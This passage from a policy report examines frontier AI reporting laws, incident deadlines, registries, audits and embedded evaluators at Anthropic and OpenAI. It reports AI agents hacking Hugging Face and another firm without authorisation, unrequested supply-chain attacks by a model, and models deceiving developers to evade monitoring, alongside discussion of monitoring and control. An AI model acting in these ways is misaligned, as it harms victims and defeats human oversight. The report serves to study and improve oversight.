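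The second duty is weaker than it sounds, because a company can replace the three-month schedule with "another reasonable schedule" of its own if it tells the office in writing. The statute also doesn't require the summary to name the model, describe what staff do with it or compare it with the public version. New York will also require summaries every three months, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

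The EU's exclusion for models still in research or development makes it debatable how many duties apply before a model goes on the market. The Commission may therefore know that a model exists and how much compute went into it, but not that thousands of employees already rely on it.

California may soon require developers to report more. On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations that a state agency had drawn up with four outside experts. They would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). They would also let the state cap such work, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan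 to stop rogue AI*, supports the plan and stresses that none of it is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December.

A figure for computing power would be easier to check than Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude "leads", but it would still need a definition. Suppose an agent uses 1,000 chip-hours to design an experiment, and the experiment uses 100,000 chip-hours to train small models. Unless a rule specified whether to count the experiment, the company could defensibly report either 1,000 or 101,000 chip-hours of automated research.

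### Release

The public has the strongest claim to information when a model is released. Customers need to know the model's purpose and limits. Companies that build on it need enough technical detail to do so safely, and outside researchers need to know how the developer ran its tests so that they can repeat them. The main danger is in publishing the details of tests on weapons or hacking, because a full account of what worked would help readers who intend harm.

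Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. For a small developer, the report has to contain only:

- the company's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output that the model supports
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on using it.

None of these items concerns danger. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did under its framework. A start-up with a frontier model but little revenue could find that the model gives real help with a biological weapon and publish a complete transparency report that doesn't mention it. (It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the report requires no statement on the subject.)

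Developers may redact only what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This seems a fair compromise, because an official who later doubts a redaction can still ask for the full version.

In the EU, providers must keep technical documentation on each model's design, training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also give separate documents to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally before release.

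#### A registry

McKernon and colleagues propose a single national registry of basic facts about every frontier model. Each entry would include the number of parameters, the compute used in training and post-training, the amount and origin of the training data, the hardware, the security measures, and the results of the developer's own tests. The registry would not require developers to hold a licence or meet a safety standard.

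California's transparency reports don't have to include parameter counts or compute, so a registry would let officials fill in the nearly empty column in the public list of late-2026 models. Officials could also see which models a proposed law would cover before passing it. To save work, a developer could group related models into a family and keep full entries only for the most capable ones.

The proposal draws on older registries. The US Food and Drug Administration lists drug makers and their products, and it collects reports of bad reactions from doctors and patients as well as manufacturers. An AI registry could collect incident reports in the same way. Registration would be enforced partly through fines set as a percentage of turnover and partly by customers, who would have to check that a model was registered before using it. Customer checks could work well for models on sale, but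 they would not cover a model that only the developer's own staff use.

### Changes after release

A developer can change a model many times after release, and most changes don't matter to anyone outside the company. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version, and each large developer's framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

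McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or update their registry entries twice a year. This is simple to administer, but a change made the day after a company confirms its entry could stay off the registry for almost six months.

Neither rule deals well with improvements outside the model. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the same weights were run in a different harness. A developer could reasonably say that it hadn't modified the model, but a regulator would still want to know about the improvement. A rule based on test results would work better here than one based on modifications. It could require a new report whenever any change, including a change of tools, moved the model to a higher danger level.

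### Incidents

Victims usually need to hear about an incident first, so they can fix the weakness and check what was taken. A regulator needs a report soon afterwards, and other developers need a warning if they might be making the same mistake. The public can normally wait until the weakness is fixed. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents to the state and, when lives are in danger, to whichever authority can respond. It doesn't require them to notify an organisation that their model has broken into.

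| Rule | Usual deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed its safety chapter | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours |
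| California's November 2026 recommendations (not law) | 48 hours | Not stated |

The AI Act requires only that providers report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines. In California and New York, the 24-hour deadline applies when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Both states also let a company amend its report as it learns more, so a developer has little excuse for waiting until it fully understands the incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains the New York rule on amendments.

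#### What counts as an incident

These deadlines matter less than the definition of a "critical safety incident". SB 53 has four kinds:

1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
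4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth kind can occur without anyone being harmed.

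So when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If a foreign intelligence service copied the complete weights of an unreleased model, the first item on the list wouldn't require the developer to report it to the state until somebody was hurt, which would be too late to serve the main purpose of an early warning.

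On 18 September Newsom told state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations would widen the definition of a reportable incident and shorten the deadline to 48 hours. Widening the definition matters much more, because under the present one even a 48-hour deadline would have produced no report about Hugging Face.

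In August, OpenAI asked for a different amendment to SB 53. It would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring might have helped OpenAI notice the Medicare breach sooner, which no reporting deadline could have done.

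#### Telling other developers, and what happens next

Some information already passes between companies. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how much the companies have used it.

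SB 53 also sets few requirements for what happens after a report. The Office of Emergency Services must review it and may pass it on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other agencies. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stronger scheme based on US rules for other security-critical industries. A developer would write a "national security case" before deployment and notify a government agency of any incident, and the agency would then take part in changing the developer's safety procedures. That last step would make the purpose of the reports clear, but it would also give the government a say in how a private company runs its security, which is a large addition to a reporting duty.

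### One model and five governments

A hypothetical company in California earns $2 billion a year and already sells an older frontier model in Europe and the United States. In month 1, it starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The run passes 10^25 operations in month 2 and 10^26 in month 4. Staff begin using the model in month 7. In month 8, one of the company's internal agents breaks into a supplier's network and copies customer records, which costs the supplier $3 million but injures nobody. The company releases the model in month 10.

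Suppose the three state laws are in force throughout, the company has signed the EU code, and it sends its internal-use summaries at the end of months 3, 6, 9 and 12. The table shows the least each government would learn.

| Month | Brussels | Sacramento | Albany | Springfield | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: training starts | Notice that the model will pass 10^25, within two weeks | Nothing | Nothing new; the company's disclosure statement is already on file | Nothing | Nothing |
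| 2: run passes 10^25 | Nothing new | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4: run passes 10^26 | Nothing new | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7: staff start using the model | Nothing new | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing | Nothing |
| 8: break-in | Possibly a report within 5 days of the company learning of it | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | A report only if the break-in meets the law's definition | Nothing |
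| 9: end of the quarter | Nothing new | Summary of any assessment of internal-use risk | The same | Nothing | Early access, if the company volunteers |
| 10: release | Report on the model's risks and safeguards | Public transparency report | The same | Public documents | Public documents |

Officials in Brussels hear of the model more than eight months before officials in Sacramento, although the company has its offices in California. If the company had chosen to send summaries every six months and nobody had called that schedule unreasonable, Sacramento would get its first summary covering the model at the end of month 12, after the public had access to the model.

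When the model crosses 10^26 operations in month 4, it meets the threshold in all three state laws, but the company does not have to notify anyone. The company already counted as a frontier developer because of what it intended to do. The threshold determines who has duties, but those duties take effect only when some other event occurs.

The EU report in month 8 is uncertain because the company could argue that its incident duties don't apply before the model is on the market, or that the break-in wasn't serious enough to require a report. The US government's position depends entirely on the company, because early access under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

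The largest gap in this example is between months 7 and 9, when a highly capable model is in daily use and has already broken into another company. The simplest way to close it would be for the developer to send the state a one-page confidential notice when training passes 10^26 operations and another when staff begin using the model outside safety tests. Each would contain a date, a compute estimate and the highest danger level the developer can't rule out. Large developers should have all three already, so the notices would take little work.

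### Where reporting breaks down

#### Frameworks that commit to little

According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and requires them only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks shortly before the law took effect. It found that companies tended to commit to "developing" safeguards without specifying which ones, and that several measured their risk relative to competitors. If every company measures risk this way, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

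There is a decent argument for starting this way. Schuett and colleagues recommend broad principles at first because the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are new, and regulators know less than the companies do. Detailed rules written now could be out of date within a year and encourage box-ticking. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes this quickly. But Schuett and colleagues make their recommendation conditional on close oversight of how companies apply the principles and an urgent effort to build the regulator's expertise.

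SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to keep its promises vague, since precise promises are easier to break. A regulator reading a framework could ask what evidence would show that the company had violated it. There is no clear answer for "We will apply appropriate safeguards," but there is one for a promise that no internal agent will have internet access until the company has finished its cyber tests.

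*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, identifies three choices California still has to make well: how detailed developers' frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should triage information about incidents. It expects these early choices to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar legal frameworks.

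#### When the clock starts

California developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. It could mean the day an engineer sees a strange log entry, the day the security team opens a case, or the day a lawyer decides the event meets the definition. New York's 72-hour deadline runs from "a determination", which suggests the last of these.

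A shorter deadline can therefore fall later than a longer one. Suppose an agent's attack shuts down hospital equipment and a patient dies. The security team discovers this on day 20, and the company takes two more weeks to determine that its model was responsible. If day 20 counts as discovery, California's 15-day deadline falls on day 35. If New York's three-day clock starts only when the company reaches its conclusion on day 34, the report is due on day 37. That reading would also give companies a reason to investigate slowly. It would be better to start the clock when anyone at the company first has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, and to have the company amend its report later.

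New York's new office can adopt rules to carry out the act, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes, so it may be able to settle this without going back to the legislature. But definitions can take a long time to settle. Khan points to the 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed.

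#### The same incident, four times

The hospital attack would probably require separate reports to agencies in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, with different deadlines and possibly different forms. The staff who understand the incident would be filling in forms during the days when they should be containing it, and each of the four agencies might assume that another was in charge. Both problems are more serious than the paperwork itself, which is a nuisance for a large company.

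SB 53 offers a partial solution by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equal or stricter reporting standards. A company that follows it would comply with California's incident rules without having to send California a report. The provision covers only federal rules, so a report to New York doesn't satisfy California. The states could get most of the benefit by agreeing on a single form and accepting copies of it. They would also need a way to warn victims abroad, since SB 53's list of permitted recipients doesn't include foreign governments.

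#### Agencies that can't read what they receive

California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and New York's go to a department that supervises banks and insurers. Both agencies know how to handle urgent or confidential information, but until recently they had little reason to employ people who can judge whether a developer's account of a deceptive model is plausible. California's SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports from developers but makes reviewing reports from the public optional, so a victim's report could go unread when staff are busy.

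Few people can do this work, and companies want to hire them too. Among those who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. The first official figures on incident reports are due that year. The law covers so few companies that it may be hard for the report to include much detail without identifying one. A low total would also be easy to misread as good news, because the attack on Hugging Face would not be counted under the state's reading of the law.

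## Checking whether what developers report is true

Developers write their own reports, so a regulator needs a way to check whether the reports are accurate and what they omit. Omissions are easier to measure than errors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each describing something a company could disclose about its main model. The indicators cover data, computing power and other inputs, the model itself, and how people use it. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

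The average score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the three figures aren't fully comparable. In 2024 companies could earn points by disclosing new information in their submissions, and in 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The new companies don't explain the whole fall, though, because Meta's score dropped by 29 points in a year, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14.

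The average also makes frontier companies look more open than they are. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, but the group that includes Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36. Companies disclosed particularly little about training data and compute. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell how much a good score reflects memorised answers.

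A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, but a false figure could earn the same point as a true one. Checking whether a company follows its own safety framework is harder still, because most of the evidence is inside the company. METR got some of that evidence for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of a report Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is one disagreement at one company, so it is weak evidence of how often companies misjudge their own thresholds.

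### What a checker needs to see

The simplest form of access, which researchers call black-box access, is sending a model questions and reading its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much, because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. A few hundred questions may be enough to show that a safeguard described in a document doesn't work.

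Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors often need more. White-box access, which means access to the model's weights and internal calculations, lets auditors attack the model more thoroughly, fine-tune it and study how it reaches its answers. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as code, training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. This is compatible with the other paper, which describes the minimum.

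How much access a checker needs depends on the claim:

| Developer's claim | What a checker would need |
|---|---|
| The released model refuses to help with cyberattacks | Ordinary queries |
| The model couldn't help much even without its safeguards | A version without safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it |
| Training used 2 × 10^26 operations | Parameter and token counts, and records of chip use |
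| Training didn't reward the model for deceiving its monitors | Training data, reward records and saved versions of the model |
| Staff use the model only under monitoring | Logs, internal documents and interviews |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published by the research institute AVERI, uses these differences to define four "AI Assurance Levels". A first-level audit typically takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditors can query several versions of the model and see a limited amount of private information. A more extensive audit takes months and also examines the company's wider practices, using internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring. At the fourth level, auditors continuously verify what the company does, understand its computing hardware and governance, and look for deception. The paper calls the result "treaty-grade" assurance, which rival governments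 might want before relying on each other's promises.

These levels help readers of an audit report judge how much its findings show. "Independent auditors found no serious problems" means much less if the auditors had three weeks to run queries than if they had access to the company's logs for a year.

### Tests by government institutes

A government institute can test a model before release and may know more about real attackers than the developer does. It needs early access, preferably to a version without safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to such a version of GPT-6 Astra, which is how it found the model's unrequested supply-chain attacks. Customers couldn't have discovered these, because the version they can buy refuses advanced cyber requests.

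The test covered one pre-release version in a simulated environment, so it couldn't show how OpenAI had trained the model or what its staff were using it for. The results became public on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. They were useful for judging the company's claims afterwards, but customers deciding at launch whether to adopt the model didn't have them.

The British institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on developers to cooperate. A developer that disliked the results could offer less access next time. Governments can also restrict their own testers. The Trump administration reportedly told the American testing centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

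### Outside audits

An auditor compares what a company does with a standard, which may be a law or the company's own framework. For example, an auditor can use network logs to check whether a company has kept its promise to keep internal agents off the internet. If the framework is vague, the audit will be weak even if the auditor is good.

In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Until then, the main American commitment to outside audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. It can't be enforced in court. Under deadlines the companies later agreed with officials, they are due to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the internal controls to be audited are settled.

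OpenAI has said that outside assessments it announced in November support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those assessments focus on whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. None focuses on biosecurity or chemical threats, which the accord also covers. OpenAI will need further audits for outsiders to check everything it promised.

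### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, and so can follow a model through training, see how employees use it before release, and ask them why they made particular decisions. The company has to provide computers, internal records and access to staff, which gives it many opportunities to limit what the evaluator learns.

#### Six days at OpenAI

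An early example was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They had six days on site, two at first and the rest over two later visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

METR's report of 26 August said about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. To read everything in six eight-hour days, the three people reviewing it would each have had to read about eight items a minute. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged in the report had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident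 or hard to understand.

The investigation still told the public much more than it would have learned from Hugging Face, which could see the attack but not the agents' messages to each other. It is good evidence that the agents coordinated on a large scale, but weaker evidence about their motives, or about anything the researchers could have noticed only by reading thousands of messages closely.

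#### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving METR this kind of access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator so far at the highest of three access levels. Like METR, evaluators at the middle level can publish without the company's approval, but they see less. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission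 to publish.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it can ask METR to remove information in limited categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

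OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations whose access differs considerably.

| Evaluator | Team and duration | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; no end date stated | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No company veto; removals in limited categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
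| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | Not stated |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | What happens inside models during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

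The details of Apollo's work come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the terms at length. The row on Transluce draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked credible partners and deserves credit for doing this voluntarily, but he thinks the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He compares Goodfire's part to contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair given the work's main audience. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a regulator shouldn't count it as an independent check on what OpenAI reports.

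The two companies set very different terms for talking to employees. Suppose an engineer believes that a monitoring tool has been missing dangerous behaviour for weeks. At Anthropic, which encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk, she could tell METR directly. At OpenAI, if she weren't on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her. Apollo also couldn't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it another way.

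Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, raised the same problem in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and objected that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

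UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Each is sometimes a good reason, but an evaluator may be unable to tell when a company overuses it. Apollo's best protection is its right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

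When these reports appear, readers should start with the list of unanswered questions. If Apollo finds no attempts at sabotage but couldn't see how the most capable internal model was being used, the finding doesn't cover the use where sabotage would matter most.

### Powers to demand answers

All the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on each company's consent. A regulator with legal powers can ask questions a company would rather not answer and punish false answers.

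The European Commission gained such powers over general-purpose AI models in August 2026 and sent its first binding requests for information that month. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. A provider that ignores the request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

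If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a provider is complying, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission test the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The provider may have to give access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to its source code. The Commission can also use this power to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

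These powers are considerable, but they work best when the Commission already knows what to ask. A request for all test results on a named model won't reveal a second model the Commission has never heard of. Unlike EU competition law, the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models don't expressly allow officials to search a company's offices. Since much of what the Commission receives will be confidential, the public may learn only whether it took action.

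Lawsuits can also obtain information that companies haven't volunteered. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that allegation, and the number depends heavily on what counts as an incident. If the case proceeds, California can seek internal documents and question employees under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. This may take years, so lawsuits are better for establishing what happened than for preventing the next incident.

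### Employees who come forward

Employees can reveal a problem that no outsider thought to ask about. They can do this without an access agreement, but they need somewhere to report the problem and protection against losing their jobs.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

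SB 53's whistleblower protection covers a fairly small group. A software engineer who notices something alarming but has no responsibility for safety may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of lawbreaking, but a dangerous practice at an AI company may be legal. A simple improvement would be to extend SB 53's protection to all employees and to contractors who test or monitor models.

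Employment contracts can also discourage people from speaking up. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the report. An employee who does speak up may have seen only part of what happened, or may have a grievance against the company, so officials need to check the account against documents and other witnesses.

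### Records from computing providers

A cloud company's records of chip use are a useful check on reported training compute because they don't come from the developer. They can also help test claims about timing. If a developer says it has paused a large training run, the records should show that it stopped using those chips or moved them to other work.

A drop in a developer's chip use at one provider may only mean that the work has moved elsewhere. To confirm a pause, a regulator would need figures from all the developer's providers and from the developer's own data centres, along with internal job records that link the chip hours to particular models.

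### Money, staff, time and secrecy

#### Who pays

Anthropic is paying Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, for the evaluation. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. An unwelcome finding could damage that partnership, which may be worth much more to Accenture than the evaluation, though Accenture might still do an excellent job. The article also mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators says that anyone embedded in a company should do no other major business with it.

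Financial auditing has long dealt with a similar problem. Since 2002, US law has barred accounting firms from selling many other services to listed companies whose accounts they audit, although the companies still pay for the audits. An AI regulator could go further by charging large developers a fee and choosing the auditors itself. A fee of 0.05% of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, probably enough to pay for a much larger team than the six people METR has at Anthropic.

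METR is funded by donations and says it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies to invite it back, and only a legal right of access would fully remove that dependence.

#### Too few people

METR is embedded at Anthropic, plans two assessments at OpenAI and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Earlier in 2026, it examined the risk from internal AI agents at four companies. Relying so heavily on one nonprofit is risky even if its work is very good, because a mistake in its methods could mislead the public about several companies at once.

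*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53, says California will need to strengthen its system for assessing AI. It would help to pay government testers more, place them with experienced evaluators, and have a second team repeat some of the most important assessments. But strict independence rules reduce the supply of qualified people, since many have worked for an AI company or own shares in one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. These rules are worth having, and letting a former employee assess a different company after a suitable gap is better than excluding that person altogether.

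AI agents can help a small team read more, but the Hugging Face investigation shows why people still have to check the agents' work. Using an AI system to decide whether similar systems have misbehaved is also awkward. Evaluators could compare results from models made by different companies, and have people read a random sample of the original records to estimate how much the agents missed.

#### Too little time

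The Hugging Face investigators had six days on site, and Transluce's pilot at OpenAI will last six weeks. Short visits can answer narrow questions, but they are a poor way to look for problems nobody expects. A regulator could require access from the start of a large training run, so that evaluators already understand the company's systems when a nearly finished model needs testing.

Even after METR spent about 11 weeks analysing data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, members of its team still disagreed about some of the results, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier.

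OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. But the delay should have a fixed limit, because otherwise a company could postpone the publication of an embarrassing finding by fixing the problem slowly.

#### Findings the public can't check

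METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states the conclusion about faster progress but leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used that right extensively. METR was allowed to say that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it described in general terms what was missing.

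Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument, since publishing the reasons for a dangerous speedup could spread it. But withholding the evidence also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, so someone outside the company should judge whether each redaction was necessary.

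Companies don't always redact heavily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The report covered the risk from agents used inside the companies, and this information may have been less useful to competitors than the methods behind Anthropic's faster research.

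Evaluators could send the full report to a regulator and publish the redacted one. Officials with the right expertise could check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion and require the company to restore anything it removed without good reason. For example, if METR's estimate of a doubling is based mainly on test scores for unreleased models, a regulator could repeat the calculation without showing those scores to Anthropic's competitors.
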